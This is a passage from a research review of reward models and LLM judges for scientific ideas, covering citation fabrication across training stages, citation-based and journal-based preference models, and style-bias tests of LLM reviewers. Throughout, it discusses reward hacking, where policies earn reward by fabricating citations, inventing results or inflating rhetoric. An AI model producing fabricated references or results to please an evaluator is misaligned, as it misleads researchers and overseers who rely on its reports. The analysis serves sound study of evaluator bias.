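Citation count is the number of citations in an answer. Citation diversity is the entropy of the cited sources, which is high when the citations are spread over many sources. Four citations to one source give a diversity of 0, while one citation to each of four sources gives a diversity of 2. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over the other answer on a feature grew by one standard deviation.

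| Judge | More diverse sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | not significant |
| Qwen 3 30B | +6.2 | not significant |
| Skywork critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

The researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on more sources but cited them less often. The same pattern appeared in ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, where people also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. The LLM judges preferred more sources too, and three to four times as strongly, but they disagreed about citation count. The Skywork critic, a larger version of the one that favoured every kind of formatting in Zhang and colleagues' tests, penalised frequent citation most. So we can't assume that reward models give credit for every citation.

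Unlike the researchers, the LLM judges could not open the cited sources. An LLM judge that favours diverse sources is therefore responding to a list of names and dates, and an invented reference adds to that list as well as a real one. SciArena's data can test this only to a limited extent because a retrieval system supplied the documents, whereas a policy without one can make references up.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured how often models fabricate citations at each stage of training, and preregistered its hypotheses and analysis. The study used 900 questions on US case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation. The study tested four open models from each of three families: the base model, the model after training on example answers,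 the model after DPO, and the final release. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one citation was to a work that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Answers without citations counted as honest.

On the rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. Some of the rise is because the final releases cite more often. For example, the base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, and its final release in 76%.

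Naboulsi also varied the prompt while keeping each model fixed. Asking for at least two academic citations raised the fabrication rate from 34% to 74% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9% to 1% in base models, although a larger base model added later fabricated more when asked. Because longer answers have room for more citations, Naboulsi also tested a prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 28 points more than this prompt did. The difference was 13 points in the originally registered analysis, before Naboulsi corrected some of the citation checks.

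These results fit the idea that training rewards answers for looking well sourced, but they don't prove it. Naboulsi states that instruction following could explain them equally well, since a model trained to follow instructions will supply two citations whether or not it can recall real ones. Proof would require changing the reward during training. The registered prediction that fabrication would rise fastest on obscure works, where the incentive to invent a reference should be strongest, also failed.

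Fabrication jumped between the base model and the stage trained on example answers, then levelled off. The jump came before any preference optimization, so a reward model or preference labels could not have caused it directly. The number of citations, however, kept growing. In all three model families, DPO raised the average per answer by 50% to 75%, as one would expect if preference labels favour answers with more sources. But DPO changes many things at once, including how readily a model follows instructions, so the increase may have another cause.

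Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of citations alone, with no information about whether the cited works exist. The model ranked output from later training stages higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. An evaluator that counted sources without checking them would therefore reward fabrication. Hou and colleagues' results show that the researchers in SciArena did not evaluate this way, and neither did the LLM judges with respect to citation count.

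Proposals are more exposed to invented citations than answers to factual questions are, because they typically open with a review of prior work that makes the new idea look necessary. A policy that can't search the literature could invent the gap it claims to fill and the studies that define it, much as it could invent preliminary results. Developers can check whether a reference exists, but it takes some work. Naboulsi's automatic lookups in five databases agreed with hand-checked labels on only 46% of a sample, largely because the databases don't cover every real work, and Naboulsi needed a language model with web search to resolve the remaining cases. Checking that a real paper supports the sentence citing it takes even more work, and a reward model that sees only the proposal's text can't make either check.

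## Reward models of research quality and what their labels contain

Judgments of research are harder to collect than choices between two chatbot answers because an expert needs a long time to read a proposal. Developers have therefore turned to existing records, such as citation counts, review scores and the journals that accepted each paper. A reward model trained on such records, or on expert ratings, is a research preference model. Its biases depend on what the records measure and on how much of the research its input text includes.

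### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built a research preference model called Scientific Judge. From 2.1 million arXiv papers posted through 2024, they paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates and labelled the one with more citations as preferred. The two counts had to differ by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics and 10% from computer science.

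Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite far more than others. Without the matching, a model could do well using only a paper's date and subject.

Scientific Judge compares two papers instead of scoring each one. Its prompt contains both titles, abstracts and publication dates, and asks which paper has more citations. The model writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. It was trained using GRPO with eight answers per pair, each rewarded 1 if it named the right paper and 0 otherwise. The prompt never mentions quality, so the model learns to forecast citations. Tong and colleagues call this ability scientific taste because they take long-run citations to reflect the community's judgment.

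The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. These pairs were easier than the training pairs, because the more-cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The scoring was stricter than in training, because a pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would score 25%, and always answering A would score 0.

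| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6% | |

The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, far below chance, so it was mostly choosing by position. Much of its gain must come from learning to ignore the order of the papers. The largest Qwen3 model's 13-point gain is better evidence of improved judgment. Its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is 11 pairs in 1,000, too few to show which model is better, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was ahead in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%).

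The skill carried over to other data. The largest model scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period. It scored 88.5% on pairs labelled by review scores from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but each of these pairs compared a paper from the top tenth of ratings with one from the bottom tenth, and the median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Biology was absent from the training data, and on 160 pairs of biology preprints, training raised the model's score only from 65.0% to 70.6%.

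### What Scientific Judge could be responding to

A model could predict citations by recognizing well-known research groups or favouring fashionable topics. Tong and colleagues tested both explanations. They collected 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. They collected another 245 pairs whose abstracts were close in meaning, as measured by comparing embeddings from a separate model. Training improved both Qwen3 models on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

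The main text and appendices report no control for wording, length or tone, and matching abstracts by topic does not control for these. When two abstracts share a topic, the model can still distinguish them by how they describe the work, as well as by their contribution and results. The topic control therefore rules out topic as an explanation for the gain, but style may still account for part of it.

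The appendices print some of the model's reasoning. The model chose Google's report on Gemini 2.5 over a paper on extracting structured information partly because of "brand power". It chose the report on Kimi k1.5, a Chinese language model, over a paper on formal verification because the abstract claimed results level with OpenAI's o1 on a popular topic. It also preferred a paper on a training algorithm that, according to its abstract, improved the latest Qwen3 models. These are all sensible grounds for predicting citations, though a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what determined its answer.

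Abstracts of finished papers are a poor basis for judging proposals. Researchers write them after they know how the study turned out, so an abstract can report that the method worked, by how much, and who has already adopted it. Scientific Judge learned from 700,000 pairs of abstracts containing this kind of evidence, which a proposal lacks. Tong and colleagues nevertheless used the 4-billion-parameter version as the reward for an idea generator, Scientific Thinker, which writes titles and abstracts for studies that nobody has run. If the reward model gives credit for reported success, the generator can earn a higher reward by inventing results.

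Some of the judge's accuracy on older papers could also come from memory. When it compared Open3D, a software library from 2018, with a method for processing 3D data, its reasoning included the library's approximate citation count. To check whether memory explains the gains, Tong and colleagues looked separately at 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the release of both Qwen3 base models. Training raised the larger model's accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%, so the model learned something that works on papers it cannot have seen.

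### Learning from journals

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to using citations as a label. Citations take years to accumulate, depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors' networks, and are unknown to a reviewer deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. They instead label each paper by the journal that accepted it. Experts in eight social science fields sorted journals into four tiers, from exceptional to limited, and each article's label is its journal's tier.

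They then trained language models to read a short description of a study and output its tier as a single word. Each field had its own models, trained on 2,094 to 5,593 examples. The test articles all appeared after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model's score in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, and every trained model beat its untrained version.

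In management, Gong and colleagues compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches where one tier got the most votes. The best of the trained models, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2%. Eleven frontier models from early 2026 averaged 31.1% when prompted with an expert rubric, and six of them never put a pitch in the lowest tier.

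The gap between 31.1% and 59.2% understates how well the untrained models judge research. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches at once and asked which was better, GPT-4.1 was right on 76.0% of 300 pairs without any training and on 84.3% after training on the tiers. The untrained model could already rank pitches reasonably well, and a good part of the benefit of training came from learning where the boundaries between tiers lie. Reinforcement learning with a group of competing proposals uses only the ranking, so the gain of about 8 points is more relevant there.

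The input to these models differs from the abstracts given to Scientific Judge. A large Qwen model rewrote each published article as a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the journal and the authors. It had instructions not to add persuasive hooks or theoretical sophistication. This removes much of the original style, since the same model wrote every pitch with a similar length and structure. But it also had instructions to keep the article's exact terminology, level of theoretical sophistication and degree of certainty, so jargon and confident claims can survive in the pitch.

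Some of the results also remain in the rewritten pitches. According to the main text, the rewriting removed methods and empirical findings, but the rewriting prompt asks for the methodological approach, and both examples in the supplement include it. One pitch, on employers' reactions to gaming skills on a résumé, describes the experimental design and gives the contribution as "highlighting a disconnect between potential skill benefits and actual hiring biases", which largely reveals the finding. The other, on employees who work hard for their families' sake, includes a promise to reveal the "dark side" of that motivation. Both pitches reveal much less than a full abstract would, but they still describe finished studies.

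### Whether the journal models read the idea

Surface cues could contribute to the results of Gong and colleagues. They argue otherwise because untrained models would have picked up on the same cues, yet scored close to chance. But an untrained model wouldn't have learned which cues go with which tier, and the training examples could teach it that. Their supplement suggests that the pitches do contain such cues. When a prompt named the journals in each tier, frontier models listed the journals in their reasoning and matched each pitch to a family of journals "by stylistic and topical cues", though this did not give them high accuracy. The lowest tier also includes journals whose main subject lies outside the field, so a model could place some pitches by topic alone.

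They also tested two of the management models on a still shorter version of each pitch, with only 40 to 60 words. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, or seven fewer pitches judged correctly out of 120. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. It had scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on the full pitches, so its accuracy there didn't reveal that its judgment depended on the longer format. The shorter version dropped theoretical framing and methodological detail along with most of the phrasing, so the test doesn't show whether the small model had relied on substance or style. That distinction matters when choosing a reward model, especially as smaller models take less compute to run during training.

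A journal's decision also depends on things other than the idea. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a modest idea can reach a top journal through excellent methods and writing, and that a strong idea can end up in a lower-ranked one because of poor execution. They treat this as noise that limits every model's accuracy equally. That is reasonable for their pitches, which keep little of the original writing. It would be wrong for a model that reads the original text, because the writing affects where a paper is published and so helps the model predict the label.

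### A cue that reversed

Scientific Judge takes the original text as input, and researchers have long linked writing to a paper's success. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which papers with clear but complex language seemed stronger to readers and received more citations. It then tests whether this link holds when a language model helps with the writing.

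They gathered preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (for social science, law and the humanities), posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To find papers written with help from a language model, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, recorded how its word choices differed from the human originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. As their measure of complexity, they reversed the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula:

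Flesch score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

An abstract that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34. One that averages 25 words and 2.0 syllables scores about 12. Lower scores indicate more complex writing. Kusumegi and colleagues examined whether complexity predicted which preprints posted since 2023 would be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

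On all three servers, papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without a language model, but less likely if they were written with one. Papers written with a language model also had more complex writing on average. The same reversal appeared for syllables per word alone, for a grammatical measure of complexity and for promotional language. It also appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, where the outcome was the reviewers' score.

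Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have found a cause. Their detector works only on abstracts, and it probably misses authors who edited the model's text heavily. The results hold after they account for the month and field of each preprint, but researchers with weaker results may have relied more on language models, so complexity would partly measure how much the model wrote. Reviewers may also have recognized and disliked the phrasing. The language models of 2023 and early 2024 wrote differently from current ones, so the size of the effect has probably changed. For a reward model, the cause matters less than the fact that the same feature pointed to better work in one group of texts and worse work in the other.

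### How an accurate reward model learns the wrong sign

In the earlier examples of stylistic bias, the labels favoured style, as when annotators chose the longer answer. A reward model can learn to favour style from research labels even if those labels reflect only substance.

Let s be the substance of a paper and t the complexity of its writing, each measured from its average in units of its standard deviation. Suppose that in human-written papers the two have a correlation of 0.3. The reward model can't read substance perfectly, so let it observe x = s + error, where the error is independent of s and t and varies as much as s does. The best linear prediction of substance from x and t is then

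0.48x + 0.16t

The model gives complexity, t, a positive weight because complexity helps predict the part of the substance that the model can't measure. If the model could measure substance without error, the weight on t would be zero. These weights aren't a mistake, and training on more human-written papers would only make the estimates more precise.

If the correlation in machine-written proposals is instead −0.3, the best prediction becomes 0.48x − 0.16t. Suppose the reward model rates two proposals as equally substantial, and one is two standard deviations more complex. The model predicts that the more complex one is better by 0.31, but on average it is worse by 0.31. The value 0.3 is only illustrative, because Kusumegi and colleagues measured publication, not substance, but any such reversal produces the same kind of error.

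Optimization weakens the cue even without a reversal. Once a policy can add complexity to any proposal, good or bad, the correlation between complexity and quality fades towards zero, but the reward model still gives complexity a positive weight.

Scientific Judge was at least as accurate on papers from 2025, when language models had become a common writing aid, as on older ones. A style cue with a small weight could still have changed sign without much effect on accuracy, because the test pairs had large gaps in citations, and topic, brand and reported results probably decided most of them. Proposals competing for reward in the same training step start from the same prompt, often address the same problem and have no real results to report. Most of the cues that Scientific Judge probably relied on in its tests would be the same for all of them, or missing, so small differences in style would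 count for more.

### When someone carries out the study

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, measured how much experts' judgments of research ideas change once a project is finished. The same researchers had previously found that experts who read only written proposals rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea written by either a human expert or a language model. Each participant spent more than 100 hours carrying out the project and wrote a four-page paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. They could therefore compare the scores each idea received as a proposal with those it received as a finished project.

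Machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than human ideas' scores on every measure: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The drop erased the advantage that the machine ideas had held as proposals, and the human ideas tended to score higher, although 43 projects are too few to establish that ranking firmly. Carrying out a project also adds variation, since a skilled researcher can rescue a weak idea, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the better researchers all received the human ideas.

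The study does not show that wording caused the high first-round scores. Machine ideas might have looked more novel for substantive reasons, such as unusual combinations of methods that turned out not to work. Either way, a reward model trained on those scores would have learned to prefer the machine ideas, although the finished projects did not support that preference. Proposal ratings are among the most natural labels for a research preference model because developers can collect them without waiting for results.

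## How judges score research ideas when only the wording changes

Si and colleagues could not tell whether machine-written ideas initially scored well because of their wording or because of what they proposed. Counterfactual edits can separate the two, and two 2026 studies applied them to research ideas and papers. Both studies tested LLM judges, so their results apply only indirectly to trained research preference models.

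### Fifteen versions of one idea

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciStyleBench, a benchmark built from 600 papers at two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Its ideas come from computer science, biology, mathematics, astronomy and economics. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote 15 versions of each idea.

| Type | Versions |
|---|---|
| Controls | Original text; paraphrase; plain version with the rhetoric removed |
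| Style only | Verbose; grand narrative (broad, visionary framing); overconfident; novelty emphasis; application framing |
| Changed substance | Hollow (persuasive, but without the support); flawed (with logical weaknesses added); enriched (with substantive information added) |
| Mixtures | Hollow with grand narrative and novelty emphasis; flawed and overconfident; enriched and verbose; grand narrative with novelty emphasis and application framing |

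The judges scored every version on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity in three settings. In the first, they saw only the idea. In the second, they also saw titles and abstracts from a fixed pool of papers in the idea's field. In the third, they saw the idea with titles and abstracts of the 50 papers most relevant to the original idea. All 15 versions of an idea came with the same papers in the same order. Each setting had 9,000 texts, for a total of 27,000 evaluations.

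Ji and colleagues summarize the scores with three metrics. The Style Bias Index measures how far a score moves when only the style changes. It averages this quantity over ideas and scoring dimensions:

|(styled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)|

The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the stronger idea a strictly higher score. The pairs are enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed. The Adversarial Win Rate is the same calculation for pairs that set a strong idea in plain language against a weak idea in persuasive language. For a good judge, the index is low and both rates are high.

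The index means little without the rates, because a judge that gave every idea the same score would have a perfect index of 0. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to review scientific papers, came close to this. With the fixed pool of literature, its index was 0.078 and both its rates were exactly 0.

### How the judges did

Four general-purpose models, prompted to score the ideas directly, averaged 0.566 on the Style Bias Index, 0.504 on substance recognition and 0.554 on adversarial wins. The models differed widely, and the table gives each one's mean over the three literature settings.

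| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Llama accounts for much of the poor average. Without it, average substance recognition would be 0.62 and the average Adversarial Win Rate 0.70. The smallest Qwen model recognized substance far more often than the larger one, but its scores also moved more when the style changed. The smallest model may have used a wider range of scores, which would raise all three numbers.

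Giving the judges literature did not make them better at recognizing substance. On average, their recognition rate was 0.54 without literature, 0.53 with the fixed pool and 0.44 with retrieved papers. The Style Bias Index fell from 0.73 to 0.64 to 0.32 across the same conditions, but most of that drop came from Llama. With retrieved papers, DeepSeek-V3.2's index fell from 0.49 to 0.20, but its recognition rate also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40. Reading 50 abstracts may have made its scores more uniform.

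Ji and colleagues also measured how far each rewrite moved an idea in the rankings. Rewrites that changed only rhetoric or framing moved ideas by 1.9 places on average, rewrites that changed the substance by 2.9, and mixtures by 3.7. Changes to substance thus mattered more than changes to style alone, which is roughly what one would want. Style can still change which ideas get through a selection step. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in rewritten form, 15.9% of the top 30, or about five ideas, differed from the top 30 for the plain versions. They did not report how much the top 30 would change if the same judge scored the plain versions twice.

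In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, the judges did better on the adversarial pairs than on the ordinary substance pairs in nine of the 12 combinations of model and setting. They should have done worse if persuasive packaging makes weak ideas win, as the title suggests. The two sets of pairs differ in other ways, and the substance gap may be larger in the adversarial ones, so we can't conclude that polish was harmless. But the clearest failure in these results is that several judges often missed differences in substance even when the weak idea had no extra polish.

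### What the Style Bias Index leaves out

The plain version appears twice in the formula for the Style Bias Index, and it cancels. What remains is

|styled − paraphrase|

If the plain version of an idea scores 6.0, the paraphrase 6.5 and the verbose version 7.0, the index is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the plain version had scored 3.0. The paraphrase is meant to control for the effect of rewording, but the formula does not subtract that effect from the effect of style.

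Because the index uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether a grand narrative raises or lowers scores. Suppose one judge scores half of the ideas half a point higher with a grand narrative and the rest half a point lower, while a second judge scores every idea half a point higher. The index is 0.5 for both, but only the second judge would consistently push a policy towards grand narratives.

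The index also counts random variation as bias. Suppose a judge ignores style, but its score for any text varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. The absolute gap between two such scores averages about 1.13 × 0.5 = 0.56 points, almost exactly what Ji and colleagues measured for the four judges. That much variation is realistic. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six LLM reviewers score the same papers ten times each, and four of the reviewers had a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a ten-point scale. SciStyleBench used other judges, and the paper doesn't state its scoring scale or how much its judges' scores varied between runs, so this doesn't prove that the measured bias is noise. But the index can't rule noise out. Averaging the signed differences would have helped, because random errors cancel out and leave any consistent preference.

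Clarity is one of the five dimensions in the index, and a judge should score it differently when the wording changes. Clarity scores moved the most, by 1.185 points, followed by feasibility scores at 0.702. If these figures cover the same judges and settings as the overall average of 0.566, the average without clarity would be about 0.41.

Both rates count a tie as a failure because the stronger idea must score strictly higher, and LLM judges that give whole-number scores tie often. A judge that ties on 30% of pairs and guesses on the rest would have a rate of 0.35, so the chance level can be below 0.5. If the larger Qwen model tied that often, its rate of 0.46 would mean it chose correctly on about two-thirds of the pairs it separated. Ji and colleagues don't report how often the judges tied. Ties probably don't explain Llama's rate of 0.02 without literature, since its index there was 1.35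 and its scores clearly varied. It may often have scored the weaker version higher.

The rates are also less precise than Ji and colleagues report. The standard errors they give equal p(1 − p)/100, where p is the rate. That is the variance of a proportion measured on 100 comparisons, and the standard error is its square root. For a rate near 0.5, the standard error would be 0.05 instead of the reported 0.0025, so gaps of less than about 0.14 between two rates could be chance. DeepSeek-V3.2's drop from 0.76 to 0.40 is much larger than that, but the larger Qwen model's drop from 0.51 to 0.42 could be chance.

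### Whether the rewrites changed only the style

DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the versions, so the benchmark shows how judges respond to the way one model conveys a grand narrative or an overconfident tone. For the verbose version, it was told to expand the description with additional detail, so it may have added useful content, as the wordier answer about exercise did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' example.

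Two annotators checked samples of the rewrites against their sources. Ji and colleagues report results for 320 pairs in the text but only 240 in the table, which omits novelty emphasis and application framing. In the table, the annotators found the scientific substance intact in 92.5% of verbose and overconfident rewrites, 90% of grand narratives, and 87.5% of the mixture of three kinds of hype. They judged the idea's quality unchanged in 90% of verbose rewrites and 82.5% of the hype mixture. The rewrites are therefore mostly faithful, but the most heavily styled ones changed the content most often, which could explain part of the judges' reaction to them.

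### Confident and hesitant versions of the same paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran their own rewriting experiment on whole papers and recorded the direction of each change in score. They sampled 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each one in four ways. The native-like version used a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences, while the non-native-like version used a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences but stayed grammatical. The high-confidence version had fewer hedges and more boosters (words such as "clearly" that express certainty), and the low-confidence version had more hedges and fewer boosters. The six LLM reviewers read one version at a time and rated it from 1 to 10.

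The table compares the high- and low-confidence versions. The percentages leave out papers whose two versions received the same rating.

| Reviewer | High-confidence version rated higher | Low-confidence version rated higher | Mean rating, original | Mean, high confidence | Mean, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
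| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers favoured the high-confidence version, each by a statistically significant margin. Most of the gaps in mean rating were under half a point, but gaps of that size can change the decision for papers near a cutoff. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the high-confidence version and rejected the low-confidence one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%.

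Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that LLM reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but the comparison with the original papers suggests that the reviewers mainly penalize heavy hedging. All six reviewers rated the low-confidence version below the original, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the high-confidence version significantly above it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the high-confidence version significantly below the original. The originals are an imperfect reference because the rewriting prompt also told Claude Opus 5 to remove every mention of an appendix, which may have lowered the rewrites' scores.

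The low-confidence rewrites also added far more hedges than the high-confidence rewrites removed. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the high-confidence versions 0.8 and the low-confidence versions 13.6. To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, Macharla Vasu and colleagues edited the rewrites further and had three of the reviewers rate them. Adding hedges to the high-confidence versions lowered ratings from all three. Removing boosters lowered ratings significantly only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adding boosters to the low-confidence versions also lowered ratings. These results resemble the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found in preference labels.

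Automatic checks measured whether the rewrites preserved content. Each rewrite scored above 0.99 for similarity to its original on two measures, but between 57% and 80% of the sentences were identical to the original, which would keep similarity high however much the others changed. AlignScore, a measure of factual consistency, was 0.965 for the high-confidence versions and 0.895 for the low-confidence ones. The low-confidence score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and boosters before comparing.

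Hedging can change what a paper claims. In a sample rewrite of the researchers' own introduction, the high-confidence version describes a method that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content, and the low-confidence version says "while seeking to preserve" it. A careful human reviewer might mark the second version down for describing a weaker method. All six LLM reviewers rated the high-confidence versions higher overall and on soundness, significance and evidence, and some of that difference may be a fair response to weaker claims.

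Native-like and non-native-like versions received nearly the same ratings, and none of the six reviewers showed a significant preference. But a non-significant shift isn't evidence that the effect is negligible, as *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) points out for metrics of review quality. To check whether their test could detect a preference, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to give substantial weight to writing style. Four of the six then significantly favoured native-like writing, GPT-5.5 by 6.8 to 1. Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 did not, so their lack of a preference in the first test is harder to interpret.

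The same data confirm that absolute score gaps are a poor measure of bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores for the two versions of a paper differed by about 1.2 points on average, in both the native/non-native pairs and the confidence pairs. It consistently favored one style only in the confidence pairs, so an index like SciStyleBench's would have been nearly the same for bias as for noise.

Rewriting a paper without a fixed list of features to change can also raise its scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a paper and its AI-written review and asked it to rewrite the paper. AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 on average without new scientific results.

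### LLM judges compared with experts

These experiments show how much judges react to wording, but not whether human experts would react the same way. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of machine-written proposals from 105 active computer science researchers. Both proposals in a pair responded to the same list of titles and abstracts, and the experts didn't know which system wrote which. They judged overall quality by choosing the idea they would rather invest time and resources in. Chen and colleagues then asked 14 language models to judge the same pairs.

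The experts also rated novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity. In the table, the length columns cover only pairs from systems of similar strength, and a tie counts as half a match in the agreement columns.

| | Experts agree with each other | LLM judges agree with experts (lowest to highest) | Experts choose the longer proposal | LLM judges choose the longer proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
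| Overall quality | 56.8% | 59.5–72.6% | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Novelty | 54.4% | 60.0–68.5% | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| Feasibility | 53.8% | 54.9–64.6% | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Significance | 56.5% | 56.3–65.7% | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 55.9% | 58.8–69.3% | 58.7% | 58.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that current LLM judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences. On overall quality, though, all 14 judges agreed with the experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. This can happen because individual votes are noisy. Suppose the experts as a group favour one proposal in each pair, and each expert picks it with probability 0.5 + d. Two experts then agree with probability 0.5 + 2d², while a judge that always picks the favoured proposal matches a single expert with probability 0.5 + d. Agreement of 56.8% between experts implies a d of 0.18, so even a perfect judge would match a single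 expert only 68% of the time.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, exceeded that limit, so the two percentages probably aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues also report the experts' chance-corrected agreement, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. For an evenly balanced choice between two options, this would mean that experts agree about 80% of the time, which would put the limit at 89%. The two limits are hard to reconcile, and without knowing the correct one we can't say how much of the gap comes from the judges. The judges' low agreement with the experts on feasibility may partly reflect disagreement among the experts, which was also greatest on that dimension.

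The LLM judges chose the longer proposal somewhat more often than the experts did for overall quality, novelty and significance, and less often for feasibility. Neither group showed a strong preference about length, but length still affected the leaderboard. When Chen and colleagues added a length term to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the systems, the new ranking for overall quality correlated at 0.84 with the old one. Leaving out half of the experts changed the ranking much less, with an average correlation of 0.98.

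As with AlpacaEval, correcting for length also removes credit for useful detail. The experts' overall ratings closely followed their ratings of specificity, and the weakest systems often wrote something like an abstract instead of a full proposal. Chen and colleagues did not rewrite any proposals, so the experts' and judges' preference for longer ones may be a preference for concrete methods.

Chen and colleagues also retested 11 judges with the two proposals in reverse order. Ten gave the same verdict in 71% to 93% of cases, but GPT-4o did so in only 45%. A policy trained on single comparisons from judges this inconsistent would be rewarded partly for whether its proposal came first or second.

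### What carries over to trained reward models

These results apply directly when a developer uses a prompted LLM judge as the reward. For a trained research preference model, they are a reason to run the same tests, but they are not enough to predict the outcome. A reward model rarely gives two different texts the same score and normally scores the same text consistently, so two of the problems with SciStyleBench would largely disappear. But its stylistic preferences could be stronger or weaker than a general-purpose judge's, or reversed.

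General-purpose judges disagree about length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges favoured longer answers even when the extra text was filler, while a Claude model slightly favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on the MT-Bench chatbot benchmark, but cautions against generalizing beyond that set-up. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models also disagreed about every kind of formatting except bold text. Results for one judge are therefore weak evidence about the direction of another's bias.

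OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on reviews, is the closest thing to a trained research judge in SciStyleBench. Whether fine-tuning helped depended on the input. Without literature, it lowered the Style Bias Index from 1.35 to 0.49 and raised the Adversarial Win Rate from 0.01 to 0.61. With the fixed pool of literature, it lowered the Adversarial Win Rate from 0.09 to 0 and substance recognition from 0.30 to 0. OpenReviewer was trained to review whole papers, not to choose between ideas, so a model trained on preference pairs could behave differently.

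A developer could run SciStyleBench's rewrites through a research preference model and record how much each one raises or lowers the score. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the developer would also need to measure how much scores vary among the policy's proposals for one prompt. An overconfident rewrite that raises the score by 0.1 would raise the advantage by 0.1 if that standard deviation is 1, but by about 1 if it is 0.1.

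## Idea generators trained against learned rewards

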